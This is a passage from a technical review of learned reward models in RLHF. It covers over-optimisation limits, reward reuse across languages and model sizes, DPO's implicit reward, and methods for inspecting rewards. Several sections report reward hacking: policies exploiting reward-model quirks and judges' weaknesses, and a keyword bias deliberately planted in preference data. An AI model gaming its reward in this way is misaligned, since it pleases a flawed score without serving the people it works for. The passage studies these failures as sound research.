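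Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. True rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each possible reply suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the original by more than

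$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

on average. The term with $M$ comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, about $2pM$ of them suitable for the prompt, and the data reveal nothing about any others. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The term with $K$ holds because the original policy chooses without regard to reward, and moving away from it by $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

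Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slightly. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at one in a thousand, the limit is $3.58\sigma$, and doubling the comparisons raises it by about 5%, to $3.77\sigma$. The logarithm also means that a divergence beyond $\log(1+2pM)$, about 6.4 for 300,000 comparisons, can't raise the limit any further but gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

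To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters compare replies, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the gold model stood in for people, and the researchers optimised by best-of-N sampling or by reweighting the original policy's probabilities, which are both simpler than reinforcement learning. Still, if the formula is roughly right, a frozen reward model supports only limited improvement, however capable the next policy is. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in policies trained directly, without a separate reward model.

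### Other languages

The best evidence for reuse in language models comes from *Reuse Your Rewards* by Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024). They trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. The tasks were summarising documents in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese, and open-ended conversation in English, Spanish or Russian. They tried both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning for summaries, but reinforcement learning didn't work on the conversation data, as the dataset's creators had also found.

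Advanced or native speakers compared the results with the same language model's output before this step. In the most successful cases, they preferred the improved version more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. Wu and colleagues also tested all 30 pairings of different languages for summaries, using best-of-N sampling and a large language model as the judge. The improved version won 58.8% of comparisons on average. Translating the human judgements and training a new reward model for each language gave 57.5% and took more work.

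In some cases a reward model from another language did better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns quirks specific to its training language, such as scoring particular words highly, and that a policy writing in that language can exploit them. A policy writing in another language seldom uses those words. As evidence, they found that word counts predicted the reward model's scores slightly better when the text was in the reward model's own language ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63). The difference is small, so the explanation remains tentative.

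The conditions were favourable, however, because the reward model and the policy both started from the same multilingual model, which had already learned to represent the two languages in related ways. The standards for a good summary are probably also similar in German and Spanish, though Wu and colleagues note that results could differ for tasks that depend more on culture. They couldn't predict from features of the languages which pairings would work best, although English was usually a good source language.

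### Other language models

The benchmark scores that developers normally check before reusing someone else's reward model may not help them choose a good one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, were correlated with worse policies after training.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, in which the reward model usually has to find the one good reply among four. To test whether its scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained only on example answers. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87, high enough to be useful to a developer.

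They trained that same language model using 17 reward models and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. "Lineage" in the table is the language model from which a reward model started. The two columns of results come from different sets of tasks, so only numbers within the same column are comparable.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 replies | After PPO |
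|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The language model scored 54.1 before PPO. The three reward models from the Llama Instruct lineage had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 replies, but PPO with them hardly improved the policy. One of them did about as well as a reward model that Malik and colleagues had deliberately made worse by reversing preferences in its training data.

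Some of these reward models differ in several ways at once, but two learned from the same preferences with the same settings and differ only in the model they started from. The one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 on the benchmark and led to a policy that scored 56.4. The one that started from the Tulu model scored about 60 and led to a policy that scored 59.5. The two starting models aren't even far apart, since both are versions of the same base model with different later training.

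All the replies in the best-of-N test came from the Tulu model. The Llama-based reward models could evidently judge those replies well, so the failure must have arisen as PPO moved the policy away from such replies. Malik and colleagues don't establish how this happened, though they find that reward models slightly favour the style of the model they started from. Weakening the penalty for departing from the original policy didn't close the gap. They tested only one policy and one training algorithm, and only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy.

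Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe for a high-scoring reward model and train their own version, instead of using the finished one. This advice weakens the argument from reuse, because the recipe consists of comparisons and a training method, and a developer who trains policies directly can keep the comparisons too. In their experiment, a policy trained with DPO on the same preferences scored 60.3, and one trained with the best of the 17 reward models scored 60.7.

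The source of the compared replies also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports results for policies that started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The win rate was 26.8% when the reward model learned from comparisons of this model's own replies, but only 22.4% when the replies came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both kinds of replies raised the win rate to 30.7% but made no difference on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The same model labelled the training comparisons and judged the final policies, so the higher win rate may reflect that model's preferences more than better answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports that reward models trained on other models' mathematical solutions improved on test data of the same kind but didn't improve the policy.

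*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its replies, so that its scores can adjust as the policy changes. This may reduce over-optimisation, but the added component is trained on one policy's activations and would probably need retraining for another policy.

### One judge for policies of different sizes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of four sizes to write stories, using the same reward models for each size. This is close to what a developer does when a stronger language model comes out. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. A developer can store and reuse them just like reward models that give scores. In each round, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a reward model picked one, and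 the researchers used DPO to train the policy on that choice.

The gold standard was a larger judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of stories from Reddit. It matched the readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The smaller judges were trained on its verdicts. Some gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, and the two kinds were also trained with different methods.

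The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings they led to worse policies by the gold judge's ratings. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the better policy would win about two in three comparisons. The gap exceeded statistical noise in five of the eight settings. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly within a single judge's training run. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

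With this type of judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best after about 460 training steps, but the policy with 4 billion peaked at around step 320 and the one with 8 billion at around step 130, after which its ratings declined. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism. With a judge of the same size that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher ratings, and the largest was still near its peak at the end of training. A reward model's success in training one policy is therefore weak evidence that it can train a larger one.

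The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable than it looks from these numbers. The gold judge also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family, so it may share some preferences with the judges that did well. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained with immediate verdicts in only 42 of them. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line, and the gold judge evidently didn't penalize the repetition.

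Training a new policy is also expensive, and *PoEM* (2026) describes a way to avoid it by reusing policies instead. Suppose a developer has trained several policies $\pi_i$ from the same reference policy, each on its own reward $R_i$ and with the same penalty $\beta$. By the formula for the best policy under a penalty, $R_i$ equals $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the new reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_iR_i$, the best policy for it satisfies

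$$\log\pi=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i w_i\big(\log\pi_i-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\text{constant}$$

The developer can therefore approximate the new policy by combining the probabilities of the old ones, without further reinforcement learning. According to *PoEM*, this often works approximately even when the new reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the old ones, because policies trained on different rewards tend to differ in only a few main ways. Errors in the new reward still affect the result, since the method approximates the policy that training on that reward would have produced.

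## The reward implied by a directly trained policy

*PoEM* derives a reward from each of several trained policies. This is a problem for the third premise of the case for learning a reward, which holds that training a policy directly produces nothing equivalent to a learned reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO and proved that the policy it produces defines a reward function, even though DPO never trains a reward model. Experiments are needed to determine whether that reward is as good as one the developer trains separately.

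### From a reward to a policy and back

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF with a penalty for departing from the reference policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty, which appeared earlier without a proof, is

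$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we use this definition to replace $r$ in the first formula, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right]$$

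The first term is the same for every policy. The expectation is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. So no policy can do better than $\pi^*$.

A developer can't simply compute $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. RLHF approaches it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms instead and solved for the reward:

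$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\text{logistic}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

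The policy is the only unknown left, and DPO adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, just as one would adjust a reward model. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, and the size of the step depends on how wrong the policy currently is about the pair. A pair that it ranks correctly by a margin of 2 gets a weight of 12%, compared with 88% for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

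### Reading the reward off the policy

Suppose a user asks whether a glass of water can stand next to a laptop, and only three replies are possible. With $\beta=1$, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Reply | True reward | Reference policy | Best policy | $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, a spill could ruin it." | 2 | 5% | 21.1% | 1.44 |
| "Better not." | 1 | 25% | 38.9% | 0.44 |
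| "Sure." | 0 | 70% | 40.0% | −0.56 |

The last column is the implicit reward. Every entry is below the true reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 0.56 here, so the differences between replies are unchanged. The first reply's reward is still 2 higher than the last's, which gives a predicted 88% chance that a person prefers the first reply to the last.

The reply "Sure." has the lowest reward but is still the most likely, because the reference policy gave it such a high probability. Ranking the replies by the trained policy's probabilities would therefore reverse their order by reward. To calculate the reward, a developer has to keep the reference policy and run each reply through both models.

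Real replies are long, so each one is very improbable, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the reference policy assigns two replies log-probabilities of −100 and −98, and the trained policy assigns them −92 and −110. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.8 and −1.2, again a difference of 2. The DPO code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns these rewards along with the training loss, so the developer doesn't have to compute them separately.

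In principle, DPO does not restrict which preferences the policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written in the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in exactly one way, after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference policy gives every reply some probability. Because of this shift, the implicit reward can't be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts. An explicit reward model trained on comparisons of replies to the same prompt has the same limitation.

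The third premise, taken literally, is therefore false for DPO. The implicit reward takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. A developer can probe it with pairs of replies or use it to train another language model.

The formula returns a number for any two language models, since every policy is the best one for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The number is meaningful after DPO because DPO has fitted it to people's choices. After ordinary RLHF, it matches the reward model only to the extent that reinforcement learning reached the best policy.

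The log-probability of a reply is a sum with one term for each word. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains, following a later paper by Rafailov, that the implicit reward is better understood as a $Q$-function, which rates a word by what can follow it, rather than as a reward for each word. The word "No" at the start of the first reply scores well because a good warning can come next. A developer who stored that score as a reward would repeat the mistake that Knox and colleagues described for advantages.

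### The case for training the policy directly

The usual argument for DPO is that it's simpler. RLHF trains several language models and has to generate new replies throughout reinforcement learning, whereas DPO runs one ordinary training procedure on a fixed set of comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as easier to implement and more stable to train. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly harm the policy. Avoiding a separate reward model is less of an advantage than it seems, because DPO fits the same kind of score to the same comparisons, and any errors in that score directly affect the policy.

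A stronger argument is that RLHF and direct training should produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that they do under idealised conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that the policies can imply and both kinds of training find the true optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however well or badly they cover the possible replies. All the information about people's preferences is in the comparisons, and a reward model can only preserve or lose it, so scoring fresh replies with the reward model adds no new human judgement.

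The first experiments favoured training the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO with a learned reward. Human judges who compared DPO and PPO summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. The researchers then tested the same policies on news articles, which were absent from their preference training. DPO won fewer comparisons with the human-written summaries than before, but still more than PPO (36% to 26%).

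The news result bears directly on reuse because a directly trained policy carried over to new prompts better than one trained through a reward model. But the experiment compared two finished policies, and nobody retrained either of them on the learned reward for news. The result also depends on how well the researchers had tuned PPO. In much later experiments by Malik and colleagues, DPO and PPO with the best available reward model performed almost equally well.

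Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, want to keep direct training but drop the implicit reward. They prove that if a DPO-type method improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it must also make the policy worse on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal, meaning that it gave replies in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose people prefer one of two replies 60% of the time and the reference policy already gives it 60% of the time. To reproduce the 60% in the Bradley-Terry formula, the implicit rewards must differ by about 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, this difference raises the probability of the favoured reply to almost 99%.

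RLHF with the same penalty aims at the same policy, so this is no reason to train a reward model, though it is a reason to consider EXPO, a method from Hu and colleagues whose training loss has no link to a reward. They report higher win rates than DPO-type methods on real preference data. One can still compute the log-ratio for an EXPO policy, but training has not fitted it to people's choices, so the third premise is closer to the truth for methods like this one.

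### How well implicit rewards judge new replies

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of explicit and implicit rewards in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, each on one of three sets of comparisons, producing an explicit reward model and a DPO policy each time. They then measured how often the reward model's score and the policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred reply higher, on held-out pairs from the same set and on pairs from five other sets.

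On the held-out pairs, the implicit and explicit rewards were almost equally accurate, at 76.7% and 76.6% averaged over the nine combinations. On the other sets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the individual comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that using the implicit reward lowered accuracy by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

The three-point gap mattered when the researchers used the scores for further training. They started with a DPO policy that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of instruction-following. They had it write replies to new prompts, ranked the replies with either the explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, trained it on the rankings, and then repeated the process. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward, so optimising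 the implicit reward again still helped, but only about a quarter as much.

The 2024 study left some room for doubt because the two kinds of training used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed most of that doubt in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two reward models that differ only in how they compute the reward. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. A language model turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, while the implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

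They did this with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, once with general chat training data and once with mathematics training data. The table gives the average share of pairs that each score ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
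| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on mathematics, it performed close to chance on a second set of mathematical problems that the explicit model handled almost perfectly. But when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward beat the explicit model by ten points. Razin and colleagues don't explain that result.

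Which kind of reward does better on a new subject may depend on the training data. When Lin and colleagues trained their smallest model on one set of chats and tested it on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After training on a different set of chats, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward model 62.0%. Together, the two studies support the view that explicit reward models handle new wording better, but not a general rule that they carry over better to new subjects.

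A score with mediocre accuracy may still help someone find faults. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on comparisons in which the better replies tended to contain a particular keyword, then tested both on pairs of replies with otherwise similar content. The explicit reward model scored the reply with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%, so the same simple test would have exposed the fault in either.

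### The same meaning in different words

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the way training changes each score. Suppose replies are one word long and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The language model computes a number for each word in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their numbers, so training on a comparison of "Yes" with "No" raises the number for "Yes", lowers the number for "No" and leaves the rest unchanged. If "Sure" and "Never" don't occur in the data, training gives the implicit reward no information about which of them is better.

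The explicit reward model learns weights for the hidden representation instead. "Sure" probably has a similar representation to "Yes", so when training changes the weights to raise the score of "Yes", the score of "Sure" also rises. Razin and colleagues prove both results for one-word replies, assuming that training doesn't change the hidden representations.

The implicit reward can be less reliable for longer replies, because making one word more likely leaves less probability for other words that would fit in the same place. If training makes "I agree" more likely at the start of a reply, "Absolutely" may become less likely there, although it means much the same. The implicit reward can therefore fall for a reply that agrees in different words and rise for one that disagrees.

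The researchers tested this with prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, and marked the agreeing ones as preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these eight replies perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned a preference for particular words that worked against other words with the same meaning.

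All parameters were free to change in these experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on the assumption in the proof. The experiments are still an extreme case, because the training data contained only eight different replies. In the chat experiment, which had varied replies, paraphrasing and translation lowered the implicit reward's score by only a few points.

Razin and colleagues reject a more obvious explanation for the gap, which is that DPO's network has to produce good replies as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. A policy can give correct replies a high implicit reward by making each of them a few times more likely than the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts and the trained policy does so seven times in a billion, the ratio is large enough for reliable ranking, but the trained policy is still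 useless for finding answers.

One experiment tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A small language model trained with DPO's loss correctly distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. When asked to produce a route, it never produced a correct one.

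### Whether checking is easier than generating

The difference between checking and generating may still explain why the policies differ. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes are equivalent in theory, then investigated why they often aren't in practice. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways, using DPO both times to keep the comparison fair. In the first, they ran DPO directly on the human comparisons. In the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

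Training with a reward model beat direct training by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, regardless of how many comparisons the researchers used. It also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO, without any new human judgements. This is strange if the reward model carries only the information in the comparisons.

Several explanations for the advantage of using a reward model failed. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly changed the result, though it should have helped if the extra replies made the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the training summaries came from one policy, so it can't be explained by reward models being better at using varied data.

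Their own explanation is close to Ng and Russell's point about succinctness. In a maze, a learner can work out what is desirable by seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without going through walls, but learning the policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to find simple functions from few examples, so a reward model may learn a simple and roughly correct rule. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies.

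If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and training a reward model first gained about one percentage point. In the other, the score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with one written by a person. Checking a summary then requires knowing the human one, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward model brought no improvement on this task. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which fits their account.

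These tests are ingenious, but in each one the explanation predicts no improvement, and a reward model that was poor for some other reason would also have produced none. This is a particular problem for the word-matching task, because the reward model had no access to the human summaries of new posts. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They studied a single kind of task, and GPT-4o judged most of the comparisons.

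Their view conflicts less with that of Razin and colleagues than it seems to. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and generating may matter for the policies, and deny only that it explains why implicit rewards rank replies less accurately. Razin and colleagues have better evidence on that narrower question, because a network that checks routes well but can't produce any is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to check this way requires learning to generate. They also suggest that reliance on particular words could be one reason DPO policies fall behind.

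The practical advice on reuse is the same whichever side is right. A developer who has the comparisons and expects to need a score later will probably get a better one by training an explicit reward model than by deriving it from a DPO policy. The developer can also do both, as Lin and colleagues recommend for repeated rounds of DPO. If only the policy and its reference remain, the implicit reward is a usable substitute. Swamy and colleagues found that a DPO policy's implicit reward improved results even when it was used to choose among that policy's own replies.

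### When only the finished model is left

Someone outside the company that trained a language model may have neither the comparisons nor the reference policy. For this case, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) use inverse reinforcement learning, treating the finished model as the expert.

The DPO formula shows that a policy's behaviour alone does not determine its implicit reward. In the laptop example, suppose an auditor knows the trained policy's exact probabilities (21.1%, 38.9% and 40.0%) but not the reference policy. If the auditor assumes that the reference policy gave all three replies equally often, the implicit rewards are −0.46, 0.15 and 0.18, and "Sure." has the highest reward instead of the lowest. Both sets of rewards fit the trained policy exactly, so further sampling from the trained model could not show which is correct.

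The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is also unknown. If the true $\beta$ was 1 and the auditor assumes 0.1, the replies keep the same order but every difference in reward shrinks to a tenth. This hardly matters for finding out which replies the reward favours, but it greatly affects the training of a new policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the warning's advantage over "Sure." would multiply its relative odds by 1.2 instead of 7.4.

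As with demonstrations from a single environment, an auditor can narrow the choice of reward by restricting its form, for instance to a penalty for toxic language that is the same for all prompts. Such a reward may describe the model's behaviour well and even predict people's judgements. The auditor would still need the reference policy to tell whether the model learned to avoid insults from human comparisons or the reference policy already avoided them.

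## Ways to inspect a learned reward function

A developer who has a reward function, whether stored separately or implied by a policy, still has to find out what it rewards. The developer can read it like a formula, query it by scoring any behaviour, even behaviour that a trained policy would never produce, or compare it with another reward function without training a policy on either. The fourth premise of the case for learning a reward is that people can examine the reward for faults. But people can also read, query and compare policies in some form, so the premise favours learning a reward only where these methods work better on the reward than on a policy.

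### Reading the function

The robot arm's score for paths was readable because each weight belonged to a named feature, such as the distance between liquids and electronics. A small decision tree is readable for the same reason. It might give a path −1 if the glass tilts by more than ten degrees, and otherwise check the distance to the laptop. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, list several methods that learn rewards as trees or logical rules, and warn that these forms can reduce performance. Such methods also need someone to name the features in advance, which is feasible for moving a glass near a laptop but much harder for writing essays.

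The weights of a neural reward model apply to thousands of unnamed hidden numbers, which some researchers try to interpret after training. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training a second network to break down the hidden numbers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model into features that people can recognise, then looking for the features that affect the reward most.

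A policy can also be readable if the developer restricts it to a small decision tree. The argument for reading the reward instead is that objectives are simpler than the means of achieving them. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict a single turn but can predict where they will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as machines become more capable, because human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now. This is plausible for the objectives themselves, but a network that has learned to approximate an objective may be far more complicated than the objective.

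### A correct reward that looks wrong

A reward function can mislead a reader even if it has only a few entries and each is easy to read. For example, a machine in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, can move only to a neighbouring cell and stops when it reaches cell 4. The intended reward is 1 for the final move and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor of 0.5. Potential shaping then changes these rewards, using potentials of 0, 4, −2 and 0 for the four cells.

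| Move | Intended reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 3 |

As always with potential shaping, the reward in the last column leaves the best policy unchanged. A reviewer would be wrong to reject it on sight, even though it appears to penalize progress from cell 2 to cell 3 and reward turning back. A machine in cell 3 gets 3 for going straight to the goal and only $4-2.5+0.75=2.25$ for turning back once first.

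Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify a reward before anyone looks at it. They search its shaped versions for the one that scores lowest on a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. One proxy is the average absolute size of the reward, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. In the corridor, the shaped reward has an average absolute size of 3.6 over the five moves. Adding potentials of 0, −4, 2 and 0 reduces this to 0.2 and restores the intended column exactly.

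The simplest equivalent reward may not be the one the developer had in mind. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same search would instead produce 0 for every move towards the goal and penalties of 0.17 and 0.19 for the two moves away from it. These numbers are the advantages, and their average size is only about 0.07. They describe the task correctly, but a reader who expected a reward at the goal would have to work out why it was missing.

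Jenner and Gleave tested the method on grids of 10 by 10 cells. They disguised simple rewards with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials, and the search recovered something close to the original each time. It worked much less well on rewards learned from artificial comparisons on the same grids, where the goal tended to be a little easier to spot afterwards but the plots were still hard to understand. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the simplified versions of learned rewards were clearer than the originals but still noisy. Shaped versions of that task's true reward came out clean, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise accurately shows errors in the learned reward. If they are right, a plot that stays noisy after simplification is a sign that the reward model has learned something wrong.

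They also point out that some equivalent rewards are easier to optimise than others, so two rewards with the same best policy may lead to different policies in practice. The plot won't show this. Reading a policy directly avoids both problems, because shaping doesn't change the best policy and the policy already reflects how training went.

### Querying it on chosen inputs

Michaud and colleagues examined neural reward functions that could not be understood just by reading them. They trained each one on the true rewards for an expert policy's steps, which should be easier than learning from human comparisons. They then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For small grids, they used the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel. For Atari games, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward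 changed. They used the maps to form hypotheses about which features the function uses, and tested these with hand-made inputs.

In one grid, the goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the machine earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward function received images from before and after each step. It needed the first image to know where the goal was, but the saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the step and 1 otherwise. This shortcut works in the training data because the machine hides the goal by standing on it.

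They then drew images that the environment would never produce. When they erased the goal, the function returned about 1, although the machine had reached nothing. When they drew two goals and the machine had just covered one, it returned about 0. When they drew many goals, it returned a large negative number. These few queries revealed a rule that good test results on ordinary data would have hidden.

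The fault did little harm in a version of the grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, and policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues had to imagine a case where the shortcut would be disastrous, in which an agent trained on this reward would head straight for an object that deletes every goal when touched.

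Their results for the game Seaquest are similar. The saliency map showed that the reward function relied on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. (In Breakout the display changes one step later, so the function had to rely on the ball.) When the researchers removed the display from Seaquest, the predicted rewards became much noisier, but a policy trained on them scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. Policies trained on the true reward lost proportionally more, falling from 1,746 to 934.

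These methods can therefore find real faults, but they treat every change in the output as important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output without changing behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can alter the policy. Michaud and colleagues add that finding no faults is weak evidence that there are none, because the methods may miss them.

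Researchers can also feed doctored images to a policy, and they made saliency maps of Atari policies before anyone made them of reward functions. But a policy outputs an action. Given the grid without a goal, it would move in some direction, and the move would not reveal that a missing goal had counted as success during training. A language model trained with DPO is an exception, because a developer can query its implicit reward.

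Making inputs by hand takes time and depends on a good guess, so Wehner and colleagues generate them automatically. Their program takes a stretch of behaviour, finds an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the average reward for each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user can infer that the function penalises swerving, or perhaps getting close to the other lane. The program searches for pairs that score well on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity between the two paths and short length.

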